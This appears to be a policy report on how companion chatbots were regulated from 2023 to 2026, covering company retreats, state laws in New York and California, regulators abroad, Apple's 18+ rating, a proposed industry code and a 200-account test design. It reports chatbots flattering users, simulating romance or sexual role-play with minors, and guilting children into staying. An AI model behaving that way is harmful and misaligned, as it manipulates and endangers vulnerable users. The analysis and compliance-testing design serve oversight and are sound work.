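| Date | Change | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika ends erotic chat | Italian order, days earlier |
| October 2024 | Character.AI limits sexual chat with minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day |
| April 2025 | Meta curbs sexual role-play on minors' accounts | Wall Street Journal tests |
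| August 2025 | Meta deletes its guidance on romantic talk with children | Questions from Reuters |
| Autumn 2025 | Character.AI removes Disney characters | Disney's letter |
| October 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, news reports and regulators' questions |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's image tools | Public outcry and regulators |
| By March 2026 | Chai ends free chat in Australia | eSafety's notice and a new code |
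| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves its adult mode | Objections from staff, advisers and investors, before launch |

In eight of the nine cases, the change followed outside pressure. Kuyda disputes this for Replika, and if she is right the number is seven. Only OpenAI stopped before the product reached customers, and even there the investors were partly outsiders and the company already faced lawsuits over ChatGPT.

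The count exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because reporters notice a company that retreats but rarely one that was careful from the start. Character.AI's filter against explicit material, for example, dates from before the lawsuits. Some companies also loosened their rules or promised to. Luka restored erotic chat because its customers protested, and Altman promised adult mode when users were complaining that ChatGPT had become too restrictive.

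Companies moved fastest when a change did little harm to their business. Meta deleted the passages from its chatbot rules within weeks, and Character.AI announced its first limits on the day of the lawsuit. Character.AI took another year to end open-ended chat with teenagers, a change that lost it about a tenth of its users. Shops and game companies similarly refused to sell M-rated games to children but did little about loot boxes.

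The pressure was also uneven. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers pursued Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, whose names readers recognized. Nomi and Chub AI, which had no dedicated safety staff, faced pressure mainly from one regulator, in a country that made up a small part of their market. Teenagers turned away by Character.AI could try either one, and nobody appears to have measured how many did.

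## Laws, store rules and a proposed code for companion chatbots, 2025 to 2026

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York and California then added much stricter ones, and Apple decided to rate apps with romantic chatbots 18+. Australia already had enforceable codes. The industry still has no code of its own. BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes in other fields, has proposed one, but as of May 2026 it had named no members and no penalty.

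Most of the new laws take effect in 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well companies obey them. But each resembles an older arrangement with a track record.

### Twelve state laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the twelve laws as they stood on September 1. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, start in 2027. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

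All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. According to Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions*, California's 2025 law requires a notice to known minors every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. Washington's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors.

Like the label on games with loot boxes, these notices inform users without limiting what a company can sell. They help users who might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. They probably do little for Replika's customers, who knew they had downloaded an AI companion and still mourned when it changed.

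The twelve laws also require companies to have a protocol for referring users who talk about suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. This could change more than the notices do, because three of the four companies that answered Australia's regulator in 2025 did not refer such users to help. Oregon goes further than most states by requiring the company to intervene again, following clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

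Ten of the states, all but New York and Rhode Island, added duties toward minors. These generally include parental controls and reasonable measures to block sexual content and prevent emotional manipulation. Connecticut and Washington restrict chatbots that feign loneliness or guilt when a child tries to end a conversation. Connecticut also forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful exchanges. A company could therefore break the law before any child has had such an exchange.

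Most of the laws apply these protections only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, and Georgia requires them to do so where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Elsewhere, a child who types a false birth date may lose the protection, as on alcohol brands' websites.

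Penalties also differ by state. Oregon lets people who suffer harm sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, while Georgia's civil penalty is up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. A company that operates nationally could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or build a different product for each state.

Congress had considered two bills but passed neither by the time Protzmann wrote. The CHATBOT Act would require parents' consent before 13- to 17-year-olds could use a chatbot. The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots and require age verification for users of every chatbot, including those used only for tasks such as spreadsheets.

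### New York makes everyone prove their age

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it can apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they cannot discuss anything else.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. They include sexually explicit content and promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. The list also bars a chatbot from encouraging secrecy or isolation, and from putting engagement ahead of its own safety rules.

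The other restrictions cover core features of companion chatbots. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotion, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, give personal opinions, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It also may not use what the user told it about their health or private life more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. The attorney general can restrict other features that simulate companionship.

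These restrictions apply to every user unless the company has established, by an approved method, that the user is an adult. Adults who refuse the check are therefore restricted too. A user's own statement of age counts only if they say they are a minor. The company must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information afterward.

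Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

New York's approach makes adults prove their age, as age-verification laws for pornography do. Unlike a pornography site, though, a chatbot company can still offer a plainer assistant to users who fail the check. Some companies may give everyone in New York the plainer version or leave the state, as Pornhub left most states with age-check laws.

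### Where encouragement becomes flattery

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, thinks New York now protects children from AI more strongly than any other state. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said several categories in New York's ban on "unsafe" chatbot behavior with children were broad or undefined, which could make the law harder to enforce (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

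Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports two of the forum's examples. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouraging the child or breaking the ban on flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a candy bar on Tuesday, the rule on old information might stop the chatbot from warning the child.

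The law also applies to a feature that produces such a reply "at any point" in a conversation. It is unclear whether a single unexpected reply would be enough for a penalty. Chatbots generate each reply afresh, so no company can promise that a forbidden one will never appear. Mastercard's rule on offensive sales shows the risk of combining a vague rule with a large fine. Banks and shops guessed at what Mastercard would dislike and removed lawful games to be safe.

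Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version on similar grounds in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The exemptions in the final law should protect a tool that can only help with coding, but they do not protect general assistants, which many children use for help with homework.

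That objection is stronger against the rules on opinions, flattery and memory than against those on sex and self-harm, where it is weak. For example, barring a homework assistant from sexual role-play with a 14-year-old does not make it less useful.

The rules also differ in how well they would survive a lawsuit. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for sexual material that is obscene for children, which helps New York defend its ban on explicit content. It does not help the rules on flattery and opinions, which are not obscene. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as speech, those rules could face strict scrutiny, the test that California's ban on selling violent games to minors failed. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that early stage. If a court strikes down one part of New York's law, the rest remains in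 force.

In November NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued to block New York's law on addictive social media feeds, according to Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*. The chatbot law borrows its approved age checks from the feeds law. It also sets minimum standards for companies to follow while those rules are not in effect, so a NetChoice victory would not necessarily end the checks.

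### California's audits

California took a different approach in Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. The table compares the two laws, using the texts from the New York State Senate and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| User of unknown age | Gets the version for children | The company uses an age signal from the device or app store, or protects every user as a child |
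| Romance | No suggestion of any personal relationship | Reasonable measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child |
| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | Reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Memory | No use of personal details from earlier sessions | Off unless a parent turns it on, with some allowance for saved chats at 16 and over |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
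| Outside check | None required | Independent audit |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents |
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

California's law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and then to reduce them. The law requires "reasonable measures," so one bad reply does not automatically break it. A company that tested its product carefully would have a defense in California but no comparable one in New York. But a company could follow a thorough process and still release a chatbot that flirts with children.

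The audit resembles the outside certification of Responsible Care, which had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents, probably because auditors checked procedures and not results. California's auditors must sign their reports under penalty of perjury, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they certify. But they mainly assess whether a company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and an audit might not show how often a child can get past the safeguards.

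The public will not see the reports either. The attorney general can ask for one only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will see the company's own description of its safety policy. By contrast, anyone could read the FTC's surveys of shops, which showed how often each chain sold M-rated games to teenagers.

A company that excludes children avoids most of the requirements of Adam's Law, though it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. The law may therefore encourage other companies to close their chatbots to minors, as Character.AI did. Whether that protects children depends on the age signal, which is only as accurate as the age on the child's phone or store account.

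### Regulators in Australia, Britain and Washington

Australia chose co-regulation, the arrangement it also uses for television. Industry associations drafted codes on keeping harmful material from children, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered them in 2025. Most took effect on March 9, 2026. They require companion chatbots to keep children from sexually explicit conversation and from material that encourages self-harm. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

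In Australia the industry wrote the detailed rules, as distillers did for their advertising, but companies cannot avoid them by declining to sign. No code examined in earlier sections quite combined an industry-written text with a regulator. The Comics Code had no regulator, and the federal age-records law for adult films had no text written by the industry.

Chai ended free access in Australia by the day before the codes began, which is the clearest early sign of an effect. This shows the company was paying attention, but children may still be able to reach sexual chat.

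The British government plans to bar under-18s from romantic chatbots. For loot boxes, ministers asked the industry to write its own principles, then to try again when these failed. The closer precedent is the duty on pornography sites to check users' ages, which Ofcom enforces. It worked on most of the largest sites, but children who kept looking found sites without checks.

Romantic chat will be harder to police than pornography. An inspector can open a website and see at once whether it shows explicit videos and asks for proof of age, but a chatbot may turn flirtatious only after a week of other conversation, and only with users who lead it there. If the ban covers only products sold as romantic companions, it will miss general assistants that can play the same part. Extending it to every chatbot capable of romance would require age checks for nearly all of them, which is close to New York's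 law.

The US FTC opened a study of seven companies in September 2025: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It required them to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from users' attention, as Engle describes in *AI Chatbot Companions*. The study does not include Replika, Chai or Nomi, whose main business is companionship. It was still running in May 2026, according to *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026).

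The FTC's study of companion chatbots resembles its investigation of violent entertainment, which reported in 2000 that companies marketed such products to children. That report mattered partly because the agency kept sending teenage testers into shops for twelve years. eSafety's notices to four companion apps have come closer to that earlier investigation than the FTC's chatbot study has so far, because eSafety published each company's answers by name. But neither agency has published regular tests of what the chatbots say to children.

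### Apple's rating for virtual partners

Apple announced its new rule on November 2, 2026. Developers could begin declaring dating and relationship features on November 16 and must do so by January 12, 2027. Apps with these features will be rated at least 18+, even if the features are a small part of the app, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

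Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* defines the feature to include a lasting character or companion that has sexual or romantic conversations with the user, whether a person scripted the replies or an AI system generated them. Under Apple's older categories, an app with only occasional erotic or sensual dialogue could carry a 13+ rating. The same dialogue from a lasting companion now brings an 18+ rating. Apple still bans graphic sexual content at any rating.

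If this rule had existed in July 2025, xAI's flirtatious character Ani should have raised Grok's rating from 12+ to 18+. Apple has not said which ratings Character.AI and Replika will receive. The result for a general assistant is less clear, because its maker can say that users introduce the romance.

Apple's rule affects a large market, with 220 million companion app downloads from Apple's and Google's stores by July 2025, according to data from the research firm Appfigures reported by Tech Times UK. But the rule covers only Apple's store, and several companions also run in a browser, where the rating has no effect.

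An 18+ rating on Apple's App Store is less restrictive than the Adults Only rating, which kept video games off consoles and led publishers to cut content. Apple will still sell an 18+ companion app to adults and can take its commission on subscriptions, so the developer has less reason to remove the romance. The rating mainly helps parents who have already set limits on a child's account.

Apple also depends on developers' answers, as it did for loot boxes. A false answer is easier to expose here, because anyone can download a companion rated 13+, talk to it for an hour and publish what it said.

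### A proposed code with no members yet

BBB National Programs has more experience with industry self-regulation than a new trade association would. Its Children's Advertising Review Unit has set standards for advertising to children under 13 since 1974. Its foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, runs the proposed AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative.

In May 2026 Mary Engle, the organization's head of policy, presented a two-phase plan. In the first phase, companies and outside experts would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use. They would collect existing lists of harms, tests of how often those harms occur, and standards for how a chatbot should behave, and would advise legislators drafting laws. In the second phase, the center would publish the safeguards, ask companies to adopt them, and set up an outside body to hold those companies to account.

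The plan lists chatbot developers, consumer brands, game and streaming companies, advertising technology firms, child psychologists and advocacy groups as participants, but doesn't name any specific companies. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation was still inviting organizations to join on its *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* page.

Consumer brands could help or hinder the code. A toy or cereal company with a chatbot on its website would readily accept strict rules, because it has a reputation with parents to protect and little to gain from romantic chat. But the companies that most need the rules would give up the most by joining, so the code could end up with twenty consumer brands and no companion app. Its list of members would look respectable, but it would have almost no effect on sexual role-play.

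The center has not said what would happen to a member that broke the safeguards. Such a body can usually publish its findings, expel the member or refer the case to a regulator. Expulsion is a weak threat if customers have never heard of the scheme. The ratings board for video games could fine publishers because console makers required its ratings. The chatbot scheme has no such partner, though Apple and Google could become one by asking companion apps for a certificate before listing them.

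### Would a code add anything to the laws?

Engle argues that a common standard need not wait for legislatures, and that parental controls at individual companies are not enough because children can open new accounts or switch apps. According to the May presentation, courts may also strike down state laws on free-speech grounds. A private code does not face that problem, and the FTC gave the same reason for relying on self-regulation of alcohol advertising.

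A code could also change faster than a statute. New York's legislature set a 12-hour limit on the use of personal details, and if the limit turns out to block useful warnings about allergies, only another act can remove it. An industry body could correct such a mistake within weeks, provided it was looking for mistakes of that kind.

Liability gives companies another reason to sign a code. Plaintiffs had filed more than 25 private cases over chatbots and mental health by May 2026, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. A company that follows a recognized standard can cite that in court as evidence of reasonable care. Plaintiffs could also use the standard against a company that ignores it, so a code could put pressure on firms that never sign.

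The main arguments against relying on a code come from the history of self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett predict that firms will restrain themselves just enough to prevent a law, but twelve states have already passed laws. Companies can still try to prevent further laws, or to win a federal law that overrides the states. A weak code might help them do this, because its members could tell Congress that they had already dealt with the problem.

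Companies that sell advertising also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more from longer conversations. Rules against sexual chat with minors cost little for a company that wants to advertise to families. Rules against flattery, or against companions that plead with users to stay, would also reduce the time adults spend chatting. The British loot box principles suggest that an industry will agree to rules like these and then not follow them.

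For these reasons a code is unlikely to work as a replacement for the laws, but it could make them more useful. California requires audits but does not yet have a well-established test for auditors to apply. If the initiative produced one and published the results, it would give parents information that Adam's Law does not.

### Dependence on an ordinary assistant

Emotional dependence can also occur with general assistants such as ChatGPT, whereas age rules assume that the danger lies in children reaching products for adults. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among ChatGPT's heaviest users, and Australian children were far more likely to have used an assistant than a companion app.

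Neither Apple's rule nor a ban on romantic chatbots would cover a teenager who confides in a homework assistant every night, because nothing sexual or romantic takes place. New York's law covers general assistants, and its rules on emotional appeals and claimed relationships directly address dependence. That is the best argument for the law's breadth, although it also creates the peanut allergy problem.

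None of these measures protects lonely adults who have passed the age check. For adults, the state laws mostly require a notice and a crisis protocol. Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. The American Psychological Association, whose representative spoke alongside Engle in May, wants governments to treat companions as a public health issue and wants outside research on how people use them.

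The objection shows that age rules are incomplete, not that they are useless. The evidence that heavy use harms adults is unsettled, and adults have a strong claim to choose their own companions. A 14-year-old has a much weaker claim to sexual role-play with a commercial product, and a rule against it is also far easier to test.

### Testing one rule with 200 accounts

If a code banned companion chatbots from sexual role-play with minors, trained adults posing as 14-year-olds could test whether an app complied. The FTC tested shops by sending in real teenagers, but nobody should ask a child to solicit sexual messages. The testers would open 200 new accounts on one app, each with a 14-year-old's birth date. On each account, a tester would follow one of a set of scripts that the company had not seen, for up to half an hour, and stop at the first reply that clearly broke the rule. Two reviewers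 who did not know which company they were judging would then compare the transcripts with a written definition of a violation. The conversations would take up to 100 hours of testers' time.

If 26 of the 200 accounts get through, the rate is 13 percent, though another 200 accounts would give a slightly different figure by chance. The standard error is the square root of 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 200, or about 2.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 points either way. The Wilson interval, which is slightly better for small percentages, gives a 95 percent range of about 9 to 18 percent.

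That range is narrow enough to show that the app would clearly have failed if the code had set a limit of 5 percent in advance. But if a second test found 14 failures in 200 attempts, or 7 percent, the improvement would only just be statistically significant. Even zero failures in 200 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which could mean 15,000 users on an app with a million teenagers.

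The calculation also treats the 200 accounts as independent trials. If 20 accounts share each script, and a weak spot in the filter affects most accounts on the same script, the test provides less information than 200 independent trials would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between accounts on the same script, 200 accounts are worth about 69 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 7 to 23 percent. Testers should therefore use many scripts and publish how the results varied between them.

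In the FTC's last survey, 13 percent of teenagers managed to buy an M-rated game, a great improvement on 85 percent in 2000. The same rate would be worse for a chatbot, because a user who is refused can try again in seconds instead of having to travel to another shop. If each attempt had an independent 13 percent chance of success, about half of the children who tried five times would get through (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if children learn from each refusal. A good test would record the result after one attempt and again after five.

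Accounts that give a true birth date test only the filter. Kentucky alleges that a child could reach Character.AI's open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, so a second group of 200 should claim to be adults and then mention being in ninth grade. A third group should pose as ordinary adults to measure how often the app wrongly refuses them, because otherwise a company could pass by blocking everyone.

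Several bodies could run such a test. eSafety and Ofcom already examine companies by name, the FTC has experience from the shops, and nonprofits such as Common Sense Media test chatbots now. A nonprofit may have an interest in alarming results, so it should publish its method and pass mark before it starts, as Xiao and Lund did for loot boxes. Companies' terms often forbid giving a false age, and producing some of the transcripts might be unlawful. A regulator could give testers permission, and a code could require its members to allow the tests.

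California's auditors could run the same test, but the attorney general would have to keep their report secret. The results would have more force if the tester published a table naming each app, including small ones such as Nomi and Chub AI. A child refused by a large company can move to a smaller one, as visitors to pornography sites did, and a test of only the best-known apps would miss that shift.

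Apple and Google could then refuse any app above the limit, or at least correct its rating. Both take a share of subscriptions, so a published table is also a check on them. Card networks could stop payments to apps that also sell through the web, though their record with game stores is a reason to let them act only on a specific test result. New York's attorney general could sue. If a court counted each of the 26 accounts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $650,000, or about four days of Character.AI's revenue in August 2026. Violations involving real children would add to that.

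A half-hour test cannot detect harm that builds up over months, such as a chatbot slowly becoming a teenager's only confidant, encouraging a diet that turns into an eating disorder, or making a user feel guilty for logging off. It also would not count the children who use a parent's account, or show how many real 14-year-olds try sexual role-play and whether those who are refused are better off.

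Studying those harms requires records that only the companies hold, such as how long people talk, how late at night, and what the chatbot tells them when they try to leave. Researchers would also need to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less. Ofcom did something like this for pornography by tracking the devices of a panel of children, but its before-and-after comparison included only five of the children.
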